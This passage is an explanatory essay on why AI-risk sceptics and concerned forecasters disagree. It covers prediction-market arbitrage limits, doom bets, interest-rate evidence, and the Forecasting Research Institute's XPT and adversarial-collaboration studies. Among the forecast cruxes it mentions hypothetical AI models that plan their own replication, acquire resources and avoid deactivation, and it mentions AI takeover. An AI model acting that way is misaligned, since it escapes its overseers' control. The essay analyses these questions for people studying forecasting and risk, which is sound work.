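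Selection of this kind doesn't show that a belief is false. Sempere's colleague acknowledges that it would also affect a new scientific theory that later turned out to be right. Sempere still put the chance of doom at around 10%, and mainly objected to estimates of 80% or more. The post is also partly a reaction to Sempere's experience of one social circle between 2016 and 2019. Panels such as LEAP now reach many experts who never joined that circle, which makes the respondents more varied, but someone still has to develop the sceptics' arguments.

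### Superforecasters went through a filter too

People who believe AI risk is high can reply that superforecasters aren't neutral either. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that mostly resolved within a year, and the world usually changes little over a few months. If one in ten of the changes a tournament asks about happens, someone who says 10% every time gets an average squared error of 0.09, while someone who always says 30% gets 0.13. Such a tournament rightly rewards people who expect continuity, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise a technology that will change the world over several decades. One superforecaster in the XPT recalled that many of the others suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

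Tournaments are also a poor test of how well people judge rare disasters, because someone who dismisses a small risk loses almost nothing unless the disaster happens. If 20 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is an 82% chance that none will happen. The superforecaster title is therefore weak evidence of skill at estimating such small probabilities.

Superforecasters on LEAP's panel have recently raised their forecasts of AI's importance faster than the experts have, which counts against the idea that superforecasters can't imagine rapid change. Whatever habits they learned from short-run questions, they abandoned a forecast of slow progress when AI improved quickly.

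## Why does nobody profit by closing the gap?

In a textbook market, traders close a price gap because they profit by doing so. Suppose an exchange sold $1 contracts on human extinction from AI by 2100, priced at the XPT experts' median, so that "yes" cost 3 cents and "no" cost 97 cents. A sceptic certain of humanity's survival could buy "no" and expect to gain 3 cents per contract. If the contract paid out in a month, that would be an annual return of 44%. But it pays out 74 years from now, so the return is about 0.04% a year.

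### What a bet on 2100 earns

A contract that costs c dollars and pays $1 after n years has an annual return of (1 ÷ c)^(1/n) − 1. The table shows this return for three trades that pay out in 2100. The last is the riskless trade described earlier.

| Trade | Cost | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| "No" on extinction | 97 cents | 0.04% |
| "No" on AI catastrophe, at the XPT experts' 12% | 88 cents | 0.17% |
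| "Yes" on one venue and "no" on another | 85 cents | 0.22% |

At the end of 2022, a 30-year inflation-protected US government bond yielded 1.6%, according to the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. At that rate, 97 cents would grow to $3.14 in today's money by 2100. The contract would pay $1, which would be worth less by then because of inflation. A sceptic who is right about AI would therefore earn more by investing at the bond rate than by buying the contract.

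The extinction contract would be a poor measure of belief even if its return were higher. "No" pays $1 only if people are alive in 2100, and the same is true of a bond that matures that year. Traders should therefore value the two equally, whether or not they expect extinction. At an interest rate of 1.6%, a bond that pays $1 in 74 years costs 31 cents. "No" should also cost 31 cents, which looks like a 69% chance of extinction even if every trader is sure that humanity will survive.

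Someone who buys "yes" on extinction can never collect, but "yes" on a catastrophe could pay out because most people might survive. A buyer who agrees with the experts' 12% estimate for a catastrophe and can buy at the superforecasters' 2.13% expects a payout of 5.6 times their stake. If the payout came in 2100, that would be an expected return of 2.4% a year, with an 88% chance of losing the whole stake. An earlier catastrophe would pay sooner, if the exchange and the currency survived it.

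An exchange could remove most of the cost of waiting by paying interest on traders' stakes. Buyers of "no" at 97 cents would still lose their entire expected gain if the exchange had more than about one chance in 2,400 of failing each year. Traders also can't cancel a position on one venue against the opposite position on another, as Gebele and Matthes point out, so they must hold both until the event resolves. Automated traders could find such pairs faster than people, but they would have to wait just as long.

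### Being right and running out of money

A trader who plans to wait for a price gap to close may run out of money first. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical contracts on German government bonds, one trading at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges as security. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands another 5,000 marks. The trade will still make money once the prices meet, but only if the arbitrageur can pay the extra deposit in the meantime.

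Most professional arbitrageurs manage other people's money. Their investors don't understand the trades well enough to evaluate them, so they judge the arbitrageurs by recent results. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of an asset that is worth $1 and will certainly return to that price. Pessimistic traders have pushed it down to 90 cents, and arbitrageurs invest everything they have, 20 cents for each existing unit of the asset.

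If the pessimism deepens, the price falls to 76 cents. The arbitrageurs have lost money, so some of their investors withdraw, and their funds shrink to 16 cents. If investors had topped the funds up to 20 cents, the price would have fallen only to 80 cents. Buying at 76 cents offers a profit of 31%, compared with 11% at the start, yet the arbitrageurs have to sell some of what they own. When the chance of a further fall is above 35%, they hold back some cash from the start, which leaves the initial price further from $1.

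Something like this happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Funds that specialised in cheap shares bought bank shares as they fell, lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Bank shares later did very well, but many of these funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

A fund that bet against AI catastrophe would be in a worse position than the arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's model, who lose their funding even though they know the true value. Suppose the fund buys "no" at 88 cents and an alarming incident then raises the price of "yes" from 12 to 20 cents. "No" falls to 80 cents and the fund has lost 9%, more than 50 years' worth of the 0.17% annual return it hoped for. Its managers can't show investors that the price is wrong, because nobody knows the true probability.

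### Betting on what other people will believe

Noise-trader risk is the danger that mistaken traders will become even more mistaken. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) shows that this risk can keep a price wrong even when nothing else about an asset is uncertain. The paper's model has two assets that pay the same dividend for ever. People can always exchange one for $1. The other exists in a fixed quantity, so its price depends on what buyers will pay. Investors buy it when young and have to sell it to the next generation when old.

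Some investors, the noise traders, misjudge next period's price by a random amount. If their errors average zero, the second asset's average price is

1 − 2γμ²σ² ÷ [r(1 + r)²],

where μ is the share of noise traders, σ measures how much their errors vary, r is the dividend and γ reflects how much investors dislike risk. With r = 5%, μ = one half, σ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the average price is 91 cents. Sensible investors know that the asset pays the same as the one that costs $1. They won't pay $1 for it, because the next generation of noise traders may be gloomy when they need to sell. Noise traders who are optimistic on average can even earn more than sensible investors, since they hold more of the risky asset, so losses don't necessarily drive them out.

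The assumption that people must sell to a later generation simplifies how shares trade, but it is nearly true of a contract on 2100. A trader who is 30 today would be 104 when it resolves. Almost everyone would have to sell before then, at a price that depends on how frightening AI seems in, say, 2045. Opinions on AI can change substantially within a year. Lifland pushed back his median date for AI that beats top experts by two years in the second half of 2025, then brought it forward by several years during 2026.

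Some traders will see these swings as an opportunity. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, define speculation as paying more for an asset because you can resell it than you would if you had to keep it for ever. In their example, a share pays a dividend of either $0 or $1 each period, and two groups of investors disagree about how often the dividend will switch between the two. A dollar next period is worth 75 cents today, and nobody can sell short. The equilibrium price in the last column follows from their equations:

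| Last dividend | Value to group 1 if held for ever | Value to group 2 if held for ever | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| $1 | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

After a period without a dividend, group 1 buys the share because it expects one soon and knows that group 2 will then overvalue the share. After a dividend, group 2 buys it for a similar reason. The price is always higher than anyone thinks the dividends are worth. A market on AGI dates could similarly show a probability that no community believes. The effect should be weaker there because traders can buy "no", which is much like selling short.

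Resale also shouldn't help believers, who can't collect on extinction. To profit by buying "yes" at 3 cents and selling it for 6 after the next frightening incident, they would need a buyer. But whoever owns the contract last will get nothing, whether or not humanity survives, so traders who reason backwards from 2100 should refuse to buy it at any price. Harrison and Kreps similarly find that a pure bubble, in which people pay only for the chance to resell, requires a market with no final date.

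### Paying the believer first

Believers can bet on the end of the world if they are paid in advance. In one such bet, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human values ends the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

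Doubling money in 13 years requires a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan regards the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would have done better, because he wouldn't have to repay the bank after the end of the world either. The economist Scott Sumner commented that without the public debate the deal was "really just a loan".

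The bet is also weak evidence of Yudkowsky's probability. Someone who values a dollar equally now and in 2030 should accept these terms only if they think the chance of doom is above 50%. But Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". Another commenter noted that Caplan also faces the risk that Yudkowsky won't be able to pay.

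Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports a second wager of this kind, with Greg Colbourn. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation on the same date. He has less time than Yudkowsky before he must repay double, so he is paying a higher annual rate.

These bets work best for people who expect disaster within a few years. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned side's median of 20% by 2100 equals a risk of about 0.3% a year. A person with that view should be willing to pay only about 0.3 percentage points more interest than someone who sees no risk. The difference between what banks charge borrowers and what they pay savers is usually larger, so the two sides would have little to gain from a deal even though their probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100.

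### Betting on early signs

People can also bet on something that should happen before a catastrophe or in place of one. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The increase is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on such growth. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it, including $200,000 from Ho.

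At these odds, the first side expects to profit if the probability is above 20%. If the second side wins, it gains 25% on its stake in a little over seven years, or about 3% a year. That is a respectable return, and everyone involved can expect to still be alive then. However, money may be worth less to MacAskill's side if it wins, because the average American will be much richer by then.

Caplan has a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will transform the world economy but isn't sure whether for better or worse. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if at least one of several dramatic changes plausibly occurs by the end of 2044. Caplan judges what is plausible, so Karnofsky has to trust him a lot.

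Some long-term bettors place their stakes with Long Bets, a service that pays the winner's chosen charity. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* calculates that this can be worse for the charity than saving the money and donating it later, because half of the growth in the invested stakes goes to the foundation that runs the service. At 5% annual growth, $100 would become about $164 after 20 years instead of $265.

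Both economic bets are about how much AI will change the world, and neither can settle how dangerous it is. If growth reaches 15%, a sceptic about extinction could lose the bet without becoming any less sceptical.

### What interest rates imply

Investors already trade on the distant future when they buy long-term bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expected either enormous growth or extinction would save less. Anyone about to become rich has little reason to save, and anyone about to die has even less. Lenders would then be able to demand higher interest rates. In the simplest version of the theory,

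r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (which includes their chance of dying), g is expected growth and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, raising certain growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

In an online post, Chow and colleagues applied a version of this model to a forecast that gave transformative AI a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. If it arrived, there was a 15% chance of extinction; otherwise, the economy would grow by 30% a year. The model produced a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without such AI. The actual rate was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points to the model's rate. They concluded that either such AI was probably further away or the bond market was badly wrong, in which case traders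 were overlooking about $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

The interest-rate argument is much more about when transformative AI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be. Raising the chance that transformative AI would cause extinction from 0% to 100% increased the model's interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. So even if the theory is right, bond prices can't show whether the concerned or the sceptical side is closer to the truth about the risk of catastrophe.

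Other economists dispute the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For instance, if AI brings new goods, people may want to save for them. The economist Caleb Maresca's models give opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expecting transformative AI pushes interest rates up well before it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a later paper of his in which growth accelerates from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The difference between the returns on shares and on safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

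Bond prices have reacted to AI news, but mostly in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' theory suggests. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, yields on some US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus's median AGI date moved earlier. Bond investors and Metaculus users therefore seem to respond to some of the same news, though they may draw different conclusions from it.

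In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average fall could mean that investors expected slower consumption growth, or that they lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. That is about a third of the annual risk implied by a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Thirty lasting changes of this size would change the annual estimate by almost 3 percentage points, which is hard to believe.

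Several explanations are consistent with investors being optimistic about AI. The gains may go to wealthy people who save much of what they receive and want safe assets. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes that investors expect faster growth to improve the government's finances, which makes its debt safer and lowers the interest it pays. Andrews and Farboodi's data can't show which of these explanations is right.

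Long-term real interest rates have nevertheless risen. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that many estimates of the natural real rate, the level that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, are about one percentage point higher than in 2020. But over the three-day periods around AI news, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on the estimate. AI news therefore doesn't explain the rise, and they consider the cause a puzzle.

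These results show how hard it would be to profit from the trade Chow and colleagues describe, in which a believer sells long-term bonds short and waits for interest rates to rise. They mention one fund that would lose about 20% of its value for each percentage point that rates rose. If rates instead fell by 0.1 points after an impressive new model appeared, the fund would gain about 2%, and the believer would lose money on news that supports their view. Chow and colleagues warned that the market could move the wrong way first, or that a sudden AI takeover could kill everyone before prices adjusted.

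Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worthless, so a chipmaker's high share price is compatible with almost any view of AI risk.

### Reputations are settled sooner than forecasts

Most forecasters don't trade on their AI estimates, but they too are judged before their long-range forecasts can be checked. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that a year or two of performance can permanently affect a fund manager's reputation. Forecasting tournaments have a similarly short horizon, so a correct view of 2100 can't improve anybody's score this year.

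Splitting the long-run question into annual ones barely helps. A 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.17% a year, and a 2.13% chance is about 0.03%. Suppose the higher figure is right and a forecaster gives the lower one every year. Under the simple squared-error score, this worsens their score by an average of 0.000002 points a year. An error of ten percentage points on one ordinary question worsens it by 0.01, as much as about 5,000 years of the smaller error.

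By contrast, a forecaster who disagrees with colleagues may lose credibility immediately. A superforecaster who announces a 20% chance of extinction may seem to have fallen for hype, and a safety researcher who announces 0.1% may no longer be taken seriously by colleagues. Keynes, whom De Long and colleagues quote, thought that investing on long-term expectations was riskier than trying to guess how the crowd would behave.

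Sceptics also have more reputation to gain than believers. They look better after every year without a disaster, while a believer who is right about extinction will get no credit because nobody will be left to give it. Yet a quiet year should hardly change anyone's mind. If the annual risk is either 0.17% or 0.03%, ten quiet years reduce the odds in favour of the higher figure by only 1.4%. The exception is people who expect a disaster by 2030, since a few quiet years would be strong evidence against their view.

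It is unclear how much these pressures affect the published estimates. When a survey reports only group medians, a respondent can give an unusual answer without public embarrassment. Social pressure could still influence which arguments people take seriously before they answer, but that is harder to measure.

### Why the gap exists in the first place

Limits to arbitrage explain why traders don't close the gap, but not why it arose. Shleifer and Vishny say that to understand a strange price, one should first find out why some traders want to buy or sell at that price, then ask what stops others from correcting it. For AI risk, the gap might have arisen from differences in information, priors or ways of reading the evidence.

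If waiting is what keeps the communities apart, they should disagree much less about AI questions that resolve within a year or so. A forecaster who is wrong about those soon loses points or money. The XPT's estimates for catastrophe give mixed support to this idea:

| Deadline | Experts' estimate divided by superforecasters' | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35 | 0.34 |
| 2050 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
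| 2100 | 5.6 | 9.9 |

The gap in percentage points grows with time, as the theory predicts, but it would probably grow anyway because the risk accumulates. The ratio between the estimates is largest for the nearest date, 2030, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because 2030 was still eight years away when people answered and very small probabilities are hard to estimate.

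Ordinary questions about AI are a fairer test. For example, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for the size of data centres in 2030. But small gaps on such questions would not prove that waiting is the problem, because forecasters also share more evidence about the near future. People with very different priors about extinction can look at the same construction plans and make the same forecast.

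Real-money markets have so far done little to help close the gap. Asterisk found that more trading went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of its sample. Much of the betting on AI isn't on the questions the communities disagree about most.

A better test would be for an exchange to offer two identical contracts on whether AI will kill at least a million people by 2040, and pay interest on the stakes in only one of them. If the probabilities on the interest-paying contract moved closer to those on an equivalent contract elsewhere, the interest lost by waiting would be part of the reason for the gap. Researchers could also ask the same people about harm from AI within one, five and twenty years. If disagreement, measured by the ratio of odds, was small at one year and grew steadily over longer periods, that would support the theory. If it was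 just as large on questions where accuracy was rewarded quickly, impatience and lack of funding could not be the main cause.

Arbitrage can correct prices even when traders don't persuade each other. So even a good result wouldn't explain why few of the XPT's participants changed their minds after months of discussion, when they could freely revise their forecasts.

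## What happened when the two sides worked through their disagreement together?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether forecasters who disagree about AI risk narrow their differences after talking at length, first with the XPT in 2022 and then with a smaller project in 2023. Neither produced much agreement. If the forecasters disagreed mainly because they belong to separate communities, their estimates should have moved closer together.

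The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design a test of their dispute. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman set out the method in 2001. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about why people often think a woman is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They agreed in advance on which experiments to run, with Mellers as arbiter, instead of criticising each other's experiments in separate papers. In such projects, each side usually also has to describe the other's view fairly and say beforehand what evidence would change its mind.

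### Four months of discussion in 2022

The XPT had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.) Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's summary of its reasoning and could revise their forecasts again.

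The XPT's organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, but not on questions about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and early signs of the long-run outcome are hard to find. The organisers therefore also offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

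According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the organisers expected forecasters to revise their forecasts in response to one another's arguments, but few did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the lack of revision would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayesians do, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. However, someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in 20 years would forecast the same way.

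Several participants posted more practical explanations under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Most of the discussion took place in comment threads. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by the time it came. The same participant never got to know their team, which consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another kept wanting to set up calls. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a few months split among a dozen topics was too little time to absorb them.

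### Eight weeks in 2023

The second project, partly a response to these complaints, produced the estimates of 0.12% and 20% discussed earlier. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the full report on it. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study.

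The project ran through April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls.

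| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two medians' odds differed by a factor of 333 at the start and 208 at the end, but little of this convergence can be credited to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six mentioned how policymakers or the public were responding to AI. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% only because the participant in the middle made that change, explaining that people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

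Thinking about the dispute led some participants to change their views. One concerned participant gave more weight to a future in which AI takes over without killing everyone. A sceptic raised their estimate from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of worry about a period when AIs are gaining control over people but aren't yet clearly superior. Overall, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

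### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, starting with the idea that the two sides hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments. At the end of the project, they asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave mostly the same answers. Both said the sceptics' case was that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for danger are theoretical and that people would probably respond in time. Both also understood the concerned group's case, which was that nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably pursue the right goals, that AIs with many different goals might seek resources and that competition makes companies careless.

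A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out the first claim on that group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The organisers themselves judged how well the lists matched. Listing an argument is also a fairly weak test of understanding it, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them. But most of the sceptics had spent weeks on the subject, so it is hard to believe that they gave low estimates because they had never heard the case for higher ones.

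### How to score a crux

The second explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, they estimated how likely an event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

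Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its "value of information", which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. Call the current estimate p and the probability of the event c. Call the estimate p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it doesn't. The value of information is

c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p),

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]. D is the average gain in logarithmic score from forecasting q instead of p when q is right.

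In one example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%. The formula scores this question at 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061, or about 0.0104. A question that revealed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score the maximum, 0.500, so Alice's question scores about 2% of the maximum. That is typical of the better cruxes for the concerned group. Even for each participant's own best question, the median score was only 5.3% of the maximum for concerned participants and 9.5% for sceptics.

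A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures whether an answer should bring two people closer together. The best crux on this measure was whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants they call Blake and Yael:

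| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The method combines the two chances in the first row by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 percentage points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%. (The study gives the expected gap as 21.48 points because it applies this percentage to the original 22.7.)

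The gap between their views widens if evaluators find the dangerous abilities. It narrows only if several years pass without such a finding and Yael becomes less worried.

By Yael's own figures, the question shouldn't close the gap at all, since Yael's average forecast after learning the answer would be 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, the same as Yael's starting forecast. Consistent forecasters never expect their forecasts to rise or fall on average. The gap is expected to narrow because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. If both gave it the same chance, each would expect the gap in percentage points to stay the same on average, however dramatic the answer. This makes cruxes much harder to find, because the two sides often agree about the near future. The organisers' post on next steps for the XPT makes the related point that if people who disagree about 2100 expect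 the same results in 2030, those results can't show who is right.

### The same event, different conclusions

The answers also allow a test of whether the two sides differ only in their priors. If they do, the same event should multiply both sides' odds by the same factor. The factors in this table are calculated from the groups' medians, starting from 0.10% for sceptics and 25% for concerned participants:

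| If this happens by 2030 | Sceptics' new estimate | Concerned group's new estimate | Sceptics' odds | Concerned group's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 0.20% | 40% | × 2 | × 2 |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | × 10 | No change |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger | 1.3% | 17% | × 13 | ÷ 1.6 |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 1% | 28% | × 10 | × 1.2 |
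| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.10% | 6% | No change | ÷ 5 |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.10% | 2% | No change | ÷ 16 |

The two groups would react the same way to a war between major powers, but not to the other events. Different priors can't explain this, so they must also read the same evidence differently.

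These factors are rough. The medians in a row may come from different people, and a median can hide a split. For example, some concerned participants thought that finding the dangerous abilities would mean less time was left, while others thought it would show that safety testing worked. Participants may also have imagined different events. A sceptic might picture an AI that only technically meets the criteria, while a concerned participant might picture one that defies a government. The question about two disasters appeared twice. The concerned group's median was 37% when they spent ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent an hour, so the disasters went from being a reason for more concern to a reason for less.

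For each side, the most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics this meant superforecasters, and for concerned participants it meant alignment researchers. The median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all if the researchers became less worried. As a result, learning the researchers' views would be expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, more than the answer to any other question would.

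Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants would simply copy their peers. They think that if trusted people changed their minds, it would more likely be a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. Even so, each side expects to recognise that evidence partly through people it already trusts.

Some subjects that dominate public debate hardly mattered to either side. The median person on each side would learn nothing about AI risk from finding out whether the US economy grows by at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government requires companies to test AI systems before release.

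### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the two sides expected different things in the long run, although they agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use what it had built. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% among concerned participants.

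When the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the two sides came much closer:

| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

These figures are medians, so those for the separate periods don't add up to the total. The bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10. A person who mainly fears widespread misery and one who mainly fears extinction can give the same answer, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. On whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the two sides' medians were 0.02% and 12%.

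The survey shows that the sceptics didn't dismiss the subject. Several considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

Even if the two sides had agreed about future economic growth, they might still have disagreed about risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. But across the two groups, ten people thought that such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower risk, and four no change. Some saw it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

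### Two ways to reason about the future

The last explanation was that the two sides had different worldviews, which affected much more than their opinions about AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future fail in practice. Concerned participants were more willing to trust an argument with several steps because they thought AI had no good precedent. They also pointed out that other species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

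A concerned participant, called Teshi in the study, described the contrast as "default-success" against "default-failure". Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. This difference in framing can change the estimated risk greatly, even when no individual step looks extreme. For example, if a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and each has a one-in-four chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires five things to go right, and each has a 95% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These figures are close to the two groups' starting medians.

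Both methods should give the same answer if the forecaster chooses the steps and probabilities correctly. Someone who gets 0.1% from one and 23% from the other has made a mistake somewhere, so making both lists is a useful check. The sceptics' summary of the other side left out this way of framing the problem.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether this was a difference in worldview. One suspected the concerned group of special pleading, unless it also trusts long arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while sceptics can point to the historical record. A third accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and it is a bad sign when people with good forecasting records aren't persuaded. This reader also thought AI safety researchers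 had more reason to be biased, since they would be some of the most important people in history if they were right.

In the XPT, participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This could reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, but some people may just give larger numbers for any disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred worldviews mainly from what participants wrote and said, so the worldview explanation is plausible but less well tested than the others.

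### Were the communities separated by a lack of contact?

The participants exchanged information for eight weeks, and the two sides' odds still differed by a factor of 208. This counts against the simplest version of the comparison with separate markets, in which forecasters disagree because information doesn't pass between their communities.

People in one community can learn what another believes without finding it credible. The median sceptic knew what alignment researchers believed but gave no weight to the possibility that those researchers might change their minds. More meetings won't fix this unless they also give each side a reason to trust the other's judgement.

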